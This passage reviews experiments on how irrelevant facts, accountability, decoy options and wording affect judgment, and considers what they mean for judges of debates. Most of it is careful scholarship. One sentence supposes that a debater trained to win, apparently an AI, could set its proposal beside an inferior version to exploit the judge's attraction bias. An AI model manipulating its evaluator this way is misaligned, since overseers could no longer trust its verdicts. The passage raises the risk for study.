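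Accountable students who read irrelevant facts also wrote more complex thoughts about Robert. Their average integrative complexity was 2.10, compared with 1.50 for students who were not accountable. When students read only the relevant fact, the two groups scored about the same. Tetlock and Boettger had predicted that complex thinking would explain the extra dilution, but the evidence is mixed. Among students who read irrelevant facts, accountability had a correlation of -0.36 with the extremity of grade predictions. Adjusting for complexity weakened the correlation to -0.21, which was no longer significant but was still more than half its original size. Results on the abuse task were similar.

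Compared with simpler thinkers, complex thinkers made less extreme predictions after reading irrelevant facts but tended to make more extreme ones after reading supporting facts. This suggests that they made more use of whatever they had read.

### What dilution gets wrong

Complexity did not explain the dilution among students who were not accountable, so ordinary dilution probably has another cause. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, who demonstrated the effect in 1981, thought that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week fits the popular picture of someone with bad grades, but less well if he also keeps plants and plays tennis. Peters and Rothbart support a version of this account in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They conclude that irrelevant details dilute a prediction when they make the person less typical of the category,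 and that more typical details can remove or even reverse the effect.

It is also unclear which of the two predictions is wrong. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments but concluded that people had combined the relevant and irrelevant evidence properly and had misjudged missing evidence. On this view, the mistake may lie in the prediction that people make from a single fact. Robert did not exist, so nobody can say whether 3.62 or 3.11 was the better guess for a student who works 31 hours a week. If study time predicts grades only weakly, the diluted guess could be more accurate. Tetlock and Boettger's results do show that accountable students changed their predictions in response to facts that other students had considered worthless.

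### Should listeners expect everything to be relevant?

Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own interpretation. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a listener can reasonably assume that what they hear is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice described relevance as one of the rules of conversation. A student who reads that Robert plays tennis may therefore conclude that the researchers consider tennis relevant. Students who expected an interview about how people use information had even more reason to think so.

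Telling readers that the information might not be useful should have weakened this assumption but may not have removed it. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that the effect would disappear if the extra facts were as absurd as a report of methane storms on Jupiter, but readers would then start to doubt the sanity of whoever supplied them.

Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) later returned to the objection, asking whether dilution is a bias, a convention of conversation "or a bit of both". Other researchers disagree about how much the assumption matters. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for their explanation. He also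 points out that dilution occurs in financial audits, where often nobody has chosen to pass on the irrelevant information, or whoever did may be trying to deceive the auditor. Igou published a reply defending the original conclusion.

In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) had witnesses supply the facts so that they would not seem to come from the experimenter. They gave 185 people a summary of a killing in Paris and asked how likely it was that the defendant had assaulted the victim. A reliable witness then reported that the defendant had threatened the victim, which raised the average estimate from 59% to 66%. Other participants also read an unreliable witness's statement that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes. Their average estimate hardly changed, going from 63% to 61%.

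Dilution therefore does not require the experimenter to present the facts directly. However, participants could have assumed that a court would not hear a witness, or that researchers would not quote one, without a reason. In a follow-up, 100 people predicted how a jury would react. They expected dilution only when the reliable witness reported the threats and the unreliable one described the clothes. Madsen and colleagues infer that dilution depends on the source's reliability. But when the unreliable witness reported the threats, participants' estimates fell, so there was no increase for the irrelevant statement to dilute.

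A debate judge has less reason than Robert's readers to assume that everything presented is relevant, because debaters want to win and may pad their speeches. The judge may still assume so out of habit. A reminder that some of the material may not matter might help, although a similar instruction did not prevent dilution in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

Whether accountability increases dilution among professionals is less certain. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) report in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* that accountability did not change the size of the effect in earlier studies of auditors. In their own experiment with internal auditors, accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how large it was, but the level to which the auditors reported made no significant difference.

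### Accountability for reasoning and for results

The effect of accountability may also depend on whether people answer for their reasoning (process accountability) or their results (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Boettger's students expected to be asked how they used information, which is closer to process accountability.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996. According to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, the participants who had to justify how they made their judgments considered irrelevant information more often. Process accountability did not make their judgments more accurate overall, but it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy in one experiment and helped them distinguish cases with different outcomes in another.

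Process accountability has looked better than outcome accountability in direct comparisons. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made estimates from several cues. People held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for their outcomes in simple tasks, where each cue contributes separately to the answer, but not in tasks where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. These comparisons cannot show whether process accountability improves judgment or outcome accountability worsens it.

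Hoffmann and colleagues therefore compared process accountability with no accountability. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous insects in drawings were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Participants made 250 estimates and learned the correct answer after each. At 20 unpredictable moments, one group also had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

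The cues interacted in this task, so people did best if they remembered similar insects instead of looking for a rule. The researchers expected that having to explain themselves would push people towards rules and make them less accurate. In a second experiment, with 110 people, each cue added a fixed amount of poison, and the researchers expected explanations to help. Neither prediction held. On new insects, the typical error on the 50-point scale was 6.2 with explanations and 5.5 without them in the first experiment, and 6.2 and 5.8 in the second. The analysis favoured no effect of explanations on accuracy in the first experiment and no improvement in the second. People who had to explain themselves were no more likely to use rules. They were slightly less confident immediately after each explanation, and those who gave better explanations were not more accurate.

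This is a useful warning against assuming that a well-explained verdict is a good one. But the task was a weak test of whether accountability affects bias. All participants earned money for accurate estimates, so even the comparison group had a reason to try hard, and the social pressure was mild because nobody expected an interview. Every cue was also relevant, so the people giving explanations had no irrelevant information to misuse.

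### When more information helps

Accountability seems to make people use more information without making them better at choosing it. This helps when they would otherwise neglect relevant information, which may be why early accountability reduced primacy in the murder trial. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, it also made students respond more strongly to supporting facts, as they should have.

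Extra information harms judgment when it is irrelevant and the judge cannot tell, or when analysing it keeps the judge from using a better method. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which filming people made them worse at learning categories that depend on an overall impression, probably because they started trying complicated rules. Filming did not impair learning when a simple rule defined the categories.

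Irrelevant details also influence moral judgments. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies (2,585 participants in total) in which people judged both good and bad actors less extremely when the descriptions included such details. In debates about values, however, people may disagree about which details are irrelevant. In the hospital debate, the fact that most patients who would benefit from screening are young matters a great deal to a judge who counts the years of life saved, but little to one who counts every life equally. Requiring 80% of people in a pretest to agree that a fact is useless would not settle this disagreement.

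Dilution can also make an order effect look smaller than it is. Suppose judges rate the case for side A from 0 to 100, and the average is 66 when side A speaks first and 46 when it speaks second. If irrelevant material moves every rating halfway to 50, the averages become 58 and 48, and the order gap falls from 20 points to 10. Accountable judges who give weight to every remark could produce this result without correcting for order. Researchers could check for this by giving some accountable judges the same speeches without the clearly irrelevant passages and seeing whether the gap returns.

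## Accountability and the appeal of options that are easy to defend

Judges who expect to justify a verdict may prefer whichever option is easiest to defend. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option supported by the best available reasons. Some of those reasons depend on which other options are offered and have little to do with the option's own merits.

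One of Simonson's choice sets contained two six-packs of beer. One cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the other cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Given only these two, 31% of students chose the cheaper beer. Its share rose to 43% when the set also included a $2.20 beer with a rating of 65, which cost more than the $1.90 beer and was no better. Its share fell to 19% when the third beer instead cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75, which made the $2.80 beer look like the better deal. Hardly anyone chose the third beer in either case.

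This is the attraction effect, in which an option gains support because the choice also includes a clearly worse version of it, which it is said to "dominate". Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated the effect in 1982. It is puzzling because a student who prefers the $2.80 beer to the $1.90 one can choose it whatever other beers are available.

Simonson also predicted a compromise effect, in which an option gains support when the other options change so that it lies in the middle. He tested this with calculators for which having more functions meant a higher chance of needing repair. Among students, 26% chose the calculator with 16 functions when the others had 24 and 32, and 48% chose it when the others had 8 and 24. Stable preferences could explain this increase only if at least 22% of students preferred 16 functions to 24 but preferred 32 to both, which would be odd because 24 lies between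 the two numbers they liked better.

Both effects make sense if people are looking for a justification. A student who does not know whether classmates care more about price or quality takes a risk by arguing that either matters more. The student can, however, point out that the $1.90 beer is better than the $2.20 beer whatever the classmates care about. A middle option is also safe to choose, because it is not the worst on either price or quality.

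Lerner and Tetlock recommended making people accountable to an audience whose views they don't know, to encourage self-criticism. That uncertainty leads a judge to consider more objections, but it might also make an easily defended option more attractive.

### Choosing in private and in front of a class

Simonson's main experiment involved 372 students at three universities. Some learned that their choices would stay confidential. Others learned that a booklet would list their choices by name, that their class would evaluate those choices and that they might have to justify them. The figures below show how much an option gained when it dominated the third option, compared with when its rival did.

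| Option | Choosing in private | Expecting to justify |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 16 points | 33 points |
| $2.80 beer | 10 points | 34 points |
| Car with the smoother ride | 30 points | 48 points |
| Car with the better mileage | 38 points | 49 points |

The attraction effect was larger under accountability for all four products, but these are not four independent results, because the two beers competed with each other, as did the two cars. Simonson also fitted a statistical model that accounted for how important each student considered each attribute. In this model, dominating another option multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 3.2 in private and 5.0 when students expected to justify their choice. The difference is statistically significant (coefficient 0.44, standard error 0.19), but the true increase could be anywhere from slight to more than twofold.

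Accountability did not have the same effect on compromise. Being the middle option multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 1.9 in private and 2.0 under accountability (coefficient for the difference 0.05, standard error 0.11). However, a pilot study with 147 students had found that accountability significantly increased both effects.

Simonson suggests that the main experiment failed to repeat the pilot's result because many students did not take the threat seriously. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the accountable group rated their chance of having to justify their choices at only 4.2 on average, compared with 2.2 in the private group. The difference was larger at Simonson's own university, where accountability did significantly increase the compromise effect. This explanation is plausible but not entirely convincing, because the same weak threat increased the attraction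 effect in the full sample.

There is reasonably good evidence that the attraction effect is stronger among people who expect to justify their decisions. The evidence that this is also true of the compromise effect is limited to a pilot study and one part of a larger sample. Summaries often omit this difference, and even the abstract of Simonson's article states that both effects tend to be stronger among people who expect to justify their decisions.

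### Avoiding criticism and having a good argument

Another experiment may explain why accountability affected the two differently. Simonson asked 100 students to rate how likely a class was to criticise particular choices and how difficult each choice would be to justify. Simonson then adjusted these ratings for how attractive each product was without the third option.

Students expected a choice that dominated another option to attract less criticism and to be easier to justify. They also expected a middle option to attract less criticism, but they did not consider it significantly easier to justify. When asked directly, 65 of the 100 students said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tended to avoid middle options. The other 35 said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tended to choose them, and students described such people as "wishy washy" or as settling for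 mediocrity.

The two ratings matter for what an evaluator asks of a judge. A judge whose verdict others will see without an explanation might choose the middle to avoid blame. A judge who must explain the verdict in writing may find that "it was in the middle" is a weak reason, while the fact that one option dominates another is a definite one. Requiring written reasons could therefore discourage lazy compromises without reducing the attraction effect.

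Simonson also recorded 21 students thinking aloud as they chose. One rated distance 10 out of 10 in importance for a supermarket and variety only 4, and first chose the nearest shop. The student then noticed that a shop with more variety was also half a mile closer than a third shop, and switched to it even though it was farther away than the first choice.

Students who chose middle options tended to talk for longer and to mention that the decision was difficult. So did students who chose a dominating option without first saying that one attribute was more important. These choices therefore do not seem to be shortcuts. Simonson concludes that accountable people think in more complex ways but do not necessarily make better decisions, much as Tetlock and Boettger found with irrelevant information.

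Accountability can encourage other cautious choices. A review by the National Academies mentions experiments in which being held accountable made people more averse to risk and to ambiguity. Both tendencies could protect a decision-maker from blame if things go wrong. In the hospital debate, an accountable judge might favour treatment simply because its benefits are better known than those of screening.

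### Justifying a choice to oneself

If accountability encourages people to look for arguments that will satisfy others, prompting them to satisfy themselves might work better. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, tested this with a warning about regret. (The decoy effect is also called the attraction effect, and the decoy is the dominated option.) In their first experiment, 62 business students chose among three jobs that differed in promotion prospects and in how interesting the work was. Some first read that they might end up in a job they disliked and wish they had picked one of the others.

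Without the warning, 87% chose the job that dominated the decoy, compared with 62% with the warning. The researchers varied which job had a decoy, so a figure of about 50% would have meant no attraction effect.

The second experiment compared the warning with accountability. Its 242 students chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. Accountable students learned that they would have to write an essay explaining their decision, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that researchers would interview some of them.

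| Group | Chose the dominating option |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 68% |
| Accountable | 76% |
| Warned about regret | 41% |

The warning eliminated the attraction effect. Accountability did not reduce it, and the apparent increase from 68% to 76% was not significant. Connolly and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have combined expecting evaluation with having to give reasons, which earlier research found to affect the attraction effect in opposite directions. The accountability instructions were also weak again, since only 49% of the accountable students said afterwards that they had expected to explain themselves.

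Students warned about regret reported thinking more about how to justify the choice to themselves, while accountable students reported thinking more about how to justify it to someone else. In their written explanations, 38% of accountable students mentioned that the decoy was worse than the dominating option, compared with about 15% of the others. Of the 53 students who mentioned this, 52 chose the dominating option. But everyone wrote their explanation after choosing, so some may have noticed that the decoy was worse only when they had to explain their choice. Accountable students also wrote much longer explanations, which gave them more room to mention it.

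The benefit of the regret warning is less certain than it appears from these figures. *Revisiting the decoy effect* (Xiao, 2021) repeated the first experiment and again found an attraction effect, but it was much smaller, and there was not enough evidence that the warning reduced it. A small effect leaves little for a warning to reduce, so this result does not refute the original finding, but it is a poor basis for recommending regret warnings. The second experiment, which compares regret with accountability, does not appear to have been repeated.

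Accountability's failure to help is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that accountability has no effect on biases that arise only because people do not know a formal rule of decision-making. Connolly and colleagues suggest that ignoring dominated options may be such a rule. Someone who has never considered why a decoy should be irrelevant can think about the choice for a long time without noticing the mistake.

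### How general is the attraction effect?

The larger dispute is whether the attraction effect matters outside experiments in which numbers describe every option. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. The effect was significant in four of five cases that used only numbers, and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute. Adding a mouldy orange, for instance, did not make people more likely to choose a fresh orange over an apple.

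In their clearest comparison, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. When the researchers gave the chances as numbers, adding a decoy with a 23% chance of winning $507 doubled the share who chose the riskier gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they showed the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, adding the decoy raised the share only from 24% to 26%.

Nobody chose the decoy in the wheel version, so people apparently noticed that it was worse. This is a problem for Simonson's explanation. If dominating the decoy helps an option by supplying a reason to choose it, it should have helped here too, since that reason applies equally to wheels and percentages. However, these participants did not expect to justify their choices, so they may have had less use for the reason.

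*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported a reliable attraction effect in only 11 of 91 attempts, and the effect was much smaller when words or pictures distinguished the options.

More recent work has found more support for the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people and varied how they displayed six consumer products. The effect was significant in 23 of 24 conditions, including most of those that used bar graphs instead of numbers. It was weaker with graphs and when the competing option stood between the decoy and the option that dominated it. This contradicts Frederick and colleagues less than it seems to, because even the bar graphs gave each attribute an explicit value, unlike a photograph of a mouldy orange.

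In real purchases, the attraction effect appears to be small at most. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Skatova and Otto, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery shops and found that dominated wines shifted preferences by roughly 1%. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, a large field experiment on a flight-booking site, found no effect. The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on presentation, and Simonson's large percentages come from the kind of display that favours it most.

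### Dominated and middle options in a dispute about values

In the hospital debate, a dominated option could be a second screening programme that costs as much as the proposed one but reaches fewer patients. The debater for screening could bring it up and correctly show that the proposed programme is better. This has no bearing on whether screening is better than treatment, but a judge who cannot decide between early detection and care for people already ill might welcome the comparison as a reason to give in the justification.

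Dominance is harder to establish here than with beer, where everyone agrees that a lower price is better. The programme that reaches fewer patients might reach more of the poorest ones, so a judge who cares about equality may not consider it worse. Still, attraction effects occur in scenarios where people trade one group's welfare against another's. Added options can also affect moral judgments in other ways. Shallow, Iliev and Medin (*Trolley problems in context*, 2011) asked people about pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In pilot data, people approved less of pushing when they could also redirect the trolley onto a side track, even if redirecting it would kill more people than pushing would.

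Most debates are in prose, and Yang and Lynn's results suggest that the attraction effect is small when words distinguish the options. But a debater that has learned to win could choose to set its proposal directly beside an inferior version and give figures for both, which is close to the arrangement that produced the strongest effect in Hasan and colleagues' experiment.

The middle option is to split the money between screening and treatment. This may be right for a judge who thinks both sides have a strong claim, but it may be the worst answer if half the money is too little to buy a scanner. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the judge chose the split on its merits or to avoid criticism.

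Researchers could test this with a version of the calculator experiment. One group of judges would choose whether to spend all, three-quarters or half of the money on screening, and another group would choose between three-quarters, half and a quarter. Both groups could therefore choose three-quarters or half. If most judges in the first group choose three-quarters and most in the second choose half, many of them must be responding to which option is in the middle. Comparing accountable with anonymous judges would then show whether accountability makes this worse. Restricting judges to the two debaters' answers would remove the middle option, but it would also prevent them from choosing a split when a split is best.

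## Telling judges to reflect and redescribe the question

Accountability pressures judges without telling them how to respond. Researchers can instead tell judges to slow down, weigh both sides and consider how else the question could be worded. If a debater arguing for screening says that it would save 200 of 600 patients, a judge could restate this as 400 deaths and check whether screening still sounds as good. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review of framing research that the effects of wording are not inevitable, because "we can always reframe an issue to ourselves or other people". It is less clear that people do this when told to.

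### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Professional philosophers should be good at this, since they regularly test their views by changing the details of a case. In one version of the trolley problem, for example, someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by flipping a switch that diverts it towards one other person. In another version, they can save the five by pushing a hiker into its path.

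*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of such cases influenced philosophers about as much as it did other people. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) gives some of the figures. When the pushing case came first, 73% of philosophers rated the two actions as morally equivalent, compared with 54% when the switch came first. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 75% and 50%. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker tend to judge the switch more harshly too, but people who have just accepted the switch still object to pushing.

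One possible defence, based on Horne and Livengood's distinction between order effects and updating effects, is that the first case might teach people something relevant to the second. But most philosophers already know both versions of the trolley problem, so they probably learn little from seeing one just before the other.

A larger follow-up from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection would help. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told a random half to take time over each case, consider arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and think about how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it. These participants saw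 a similar reminder after each case and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with the case still on the screen. The other half received no special instructions.

Participants rated the switch case and one other trolley case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second. They then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded as lives saved and the other as deaths. On the first problem they answered, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

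Reflection roughly doubled the median time people spent on the trolley cases, from 49 to 98 seconds for the first case and from 34 to 66 seconds for the second. It did not detectably reduce the order effect or the framing effect, among either philosophers or other participants.

Expertise didn't help either. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had a stable opinion about it showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as equivalent when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. The larger shift among the ethicists could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that specialist judges are less prone to order effects.

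In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also seemed to change which general principles philosophers accepted, but this result did not replicate. Of those who saw the switch case first, 62% agreed that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%. There is therefore much firmer evidence that order changes judgments about particular cases than that it changes people's principles.

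Newer work broadly supports the finding about expertise. In a preregistered experiment, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Among philosophers, only the kind of framing used in the disease problem had a clearly significant effect. Laypeople were also influenced by a simpler change of wording, in which a statement about diverting a shark ended with either five swimmers being saved or a fisherman being killed. Philosophers may be better at ignoring this simpler change, but its effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Overall, the framing effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers than laypeople, but not significantly so. The experiment included no instruction to reflect, so it isn't a second test of that remedy.

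### Was it a fair test?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that they had at least a 95% chance of detecting effects conventionally called small. However, the study could still have missed a modest benefit from reflection. On the first disease-type problem, the wording changed the share of risky choices by about 42 percentage points across all participants. Their power figures imply that they would almost certainly have detected a reduction in this gap to about 25 points, but would have had only an even chance of detecting a reduction to 33. The study therefore rules out only a large benefit.

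Fifteen seconds of reflection was enough to change people's judgments. Only 39% of those who had to reflect rated the two trolley cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection seems to have led people to see more of a moral difference between the cases without making them less sensitive to the order in which they saw them.

A bigger problem is that the instruction asked for several things at once, and nobody checked which of them people did. A participant could spend a full minute on arguments about pushing hikers, or on whether it is right to gamble with lives, and never turn "200 people will be saved" into a number of deaths. The experiment therefore shows the effect of asking people to redescribe a question, which may be quite different from the effect of actually redescribing it.

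Longer delays do not seem to work better. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think harder about four philosophical puzzles, such as whether someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock knows what time it is. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected to give detailed reasons, could earn double pay for a correct answer, or solved a mathematical puzzle first. Almost none of these measures changed people's answers. However, in a repeat of the clock experiment with 264 people, offering extra pay moved answers further from the view most philosophers hold.

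These experiments mostly measured whether reflection changes judgments at all, not whether it reduces order or framing effects. They also tested what Kneer and colleagues call thin reflection, meaning only that people pay attention and make an effort. Some philosophers have a more demanding idea of reflection. Kauppinen, for example, holds that finding out what someone really thinks about a case requires a dialogue in which a questioner varies the examples, draws out implications and offers alternative interpretations. None of the experiments tested such a dialogue, which is closer to a debate than sitting alone in front of a screen for 15 seconds is.

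### Writing down reasons

Researchers can check that people have done a written task, which is one advantage over asking them to reflect. The simplest such task is explaining a choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 Princeton students a selection of seven framing problems. All the students had to state their preference, and half also had to briefly give their reasons.

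All seven problems produced a framing effect, and giving reasons did not reliably reduce the effect in any of them. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the effect was significant only among students who gave reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir give this result little weight because they ran 28 tests of whether giving reasons or enjoying effortful thought changed the framing effects, and one significant result is about what they would expect by chance.

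Earlier experiments had given mixed results. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Takemura found no framing effect among people who justified their choices in one study, but in another, 54% of such people chose the risky option when it was worded as a gain and 81% when it was worded as a loss. Miller and Fagley found a framing effect on the disease problem and on some gambles only under certain conditions. Several of their problems produced no framing effect even among people who did not have to explain their choices, so those problems could not show whether explaining reduces the effect.

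In the most encouraging result, Sieck and Yates (1997) found that written justifications reduced the framing effect in the disease problem. But LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the reduction appeared only when participants had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, the share who chose the sure option differed by 18 percentage points between the two wordings. The wait may have led people to think of other ways to see the problem, or it may have given them time to forget the original wording. A comparison group that spent the 50 minutes on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations.

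Explaining a choice may do so little because people mostly write down arguments that the wording of the problem has already suggested to them. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) asked people to list their thoughts about a problem of the same kind. Those who read about gains listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than those who read about losses, and this difference statistically accounted for at least part of the framing effect. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues found that writing a reason supporting an answer hardly changed people's overconfidence.

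On this account, a written task should work better if people must give arguments for every option before they choose. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues tested this in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008) with 102 students who read three descriptions of medical treatments. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Wording influenced the comparison group's choices in two of the three cases, but had no significant effect in either of those two among the students who made lists.

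This is encouraging for a task that takes a few minutes, but dividing 102 students between two tasks and two wordings leaves only about 25 in each group. With groups this small, a framing gap of 20 points would usually not be statistically significant, so the lists may have reduced the effect without removing it. The abstract also doesn't report a test of whether the framing effect differed between the two tasks.

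The benefit may also depend on who makes the lists. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, a thesis by Woodhead (2006) supervised by one of the same researchers, used a similar questionnaire with decisions about lung cancer. Without the questionnaire, younger adults showed framing effects with two of three ways of presenting the statistics, and they showed none when they completed it. Older adults showed a framing effect with one way of presenting the statistics without the questionnaire, and with two when they completed it. The questionnaire did not protect older adults from framing effects, though it would be premature to conclude that it made their judgments worse. Older adults who had received or provided care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less susceptible to the wording.

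None of these written tasks required people to restate the problem in the opposite terms. A patient who has read that 90% survive surgery and is asked to list its disadvantages might write that 10% die, but could equally well write that surgery is painful. A direct test would have some participants rewrite every number of survivors as a number of deaths, or the reverse, and then choose. In a debate, judges could do the same with each side's main claim. It would be easier to check that judges had rewritten a claim than that they had imagined another description, but there is not yet good evidence that rewriting works.

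### Thoughtful people and the first description

In their first experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir found almost no correlation (0.02) between students' enjoyment of effortful thinking, measured by questionnaire, and how often their choices followed the wording. If reflection protected people from framing, those who enjoy effortful thinking should be less susceptible even without instructions. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, similarly note that research on deliberate thinkers and framing has tended to find small effects.

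In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both wordings of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. This time the more thoughtful students were more consistent. Of those who scored above the median on the questionnaire, 79% made the same choice both times, compared with 65% of those below it.

But the wording they saw first influenced both groups equally. Among all students, 25% chose the risky option if they first read about lives saved, and 57% if they first read about deaths. The thoughtful students were more likely to notice that the second problem was the same as the first and stick to their earlier answer, even though the wording had influenced it. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore call their consistency "an artifact of sorts". They also cite a study by Levin and colleagues in which people saw the two wordings a week apart, and thoughtful people were no more consistent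 than anyone else.

These results help explain why telling people to reflect has been so disappointing. Someone who reads only that 200 people will be saved has no conflict to resolve, however hard they think. Careful thought seems to become useful once people have a second description to compare with the first, and they rarely produce one themselves.

### Hearing the other description from someone else

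An opponent can supply that second description. In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) showed some people one wording of a problem before they chose, and showed others that wording followed by the opposite one. Other participants discussed the problem, either in groups whose members had all read the same wording or in mixed groups whose members had read different ones. Framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people saw competing wordings or took part in a mixed discussion.

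Yaniv (2011), in *Group diversity and decision quality*, had people consider a choice individually and then discuss the same problem, or a related one, as a group. Discussion amplified the framing effect when all the members had seen the same wording, but when they had seen different wordings, the groups' preferences converged and the effect fell to zero.

A panel of judges could therefore do worse than a single judge if all its members use the same one-sided summary of a debate. Each judge would hear the others independently reach the conclusion the summary encouraged, and might take their agreement as confirmation. An easy way to avoid this would be to give half the panel a summary worded in terms of survivors and the other half one worded in terms of deaths.

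Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment also tests competing descriptions, though less obviously. Everyone who answered a problem about lives saved also answered one about deaths, although one problem concerned a disease and the other a nuclear accident. In the second problem, choices were much closer to an even split. The reported odds ratios suggest that the framing gap almost vanished, with about 60% of people choosing the risky option under either wording. Seeing the opposite wording in a similar problem apparently reduced the framing effect far more than being told to imagine it.

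The gap could have vanished even if wording had influenced nearly everyone, so its disappearance doesn't show that people had learned to ignore the wording. If everyone had repeated their first choice, the framing effect would have appeared to reverse, because those whose second problem was about lives saved had started with deaths, and most of them would have chosen the risky option again. If some people repeated their first choice and others followed the new wording, the two tendencies could cancel out, and both groups would then choose the risky option equally often.

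The result does count against one defense of the framing effect as rational. Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die." Given those readings, it would make sense to prefer the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording of the second problem was just as open to this reading, so the usual pattern should have appeared there too. They add that philosophers familiar with framing research would presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

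When every judge hears both descriptions, researchers can no longer compare a group that heard only about survivors with a group that heard only about deaths. They can instead compare judges who heard "200 saved" first with judges who heard "400 dead" first.

Even then, agreement between the groups could reflect confusion as much as understanding. LeBoeuf and Shafir observe that people who know both descriptions usually fail to combine them into a single view. They feel pulled back and forth, as when a drawing of a cube seems to face one way and then the other. Judges in this state might split evenly whatever the merits of the two sides. In a debate about values, it would help to ask them whether they consider the two descriptions equivalent, and whether their verdict rests on something the descriptions share.

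A debate is more like Druckman's and Yaniv's mixed conditions than like solitary reflection. But the people in their discussion groups presumably said what they thought after reading the problem, whereas debaters are advocates who choose their words to win. Judges who know this may discount both debaters' descriptions of the question, as Nemeth's participants discounted a devil's advocate.

On the other hand, if talk of lives saved makes a safe treatment look better than a risky one, the speaker for the risky treatment gains by talking about deaths. Neither speaker has this incentive when a description influences the judge without favoring either of them. In the hospital case, both debaters might accept a question about how to spend the last of this year's funds. A judge asked which patients to turn away might instead want to delay the decision or look for more money, but neither debater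 would have a reason to reword the question that way.

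## Showing people their own inconsistent choices

People who have answered the same question under two descriptions may not notice that their answers conflict. Researchers can collect answers to questions that some principle treats as equivalent, such as one about saving 200 of 600 patients and one about 400 of them dying, and then show people any answers that conflict. People can change one answer, change both, or leave the conflict standing because the questions seem different after all. Unlike an instruction to imagine another description, this procedure ensures that people see a second one.

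In a famous early case, over lunch in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between gambles. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

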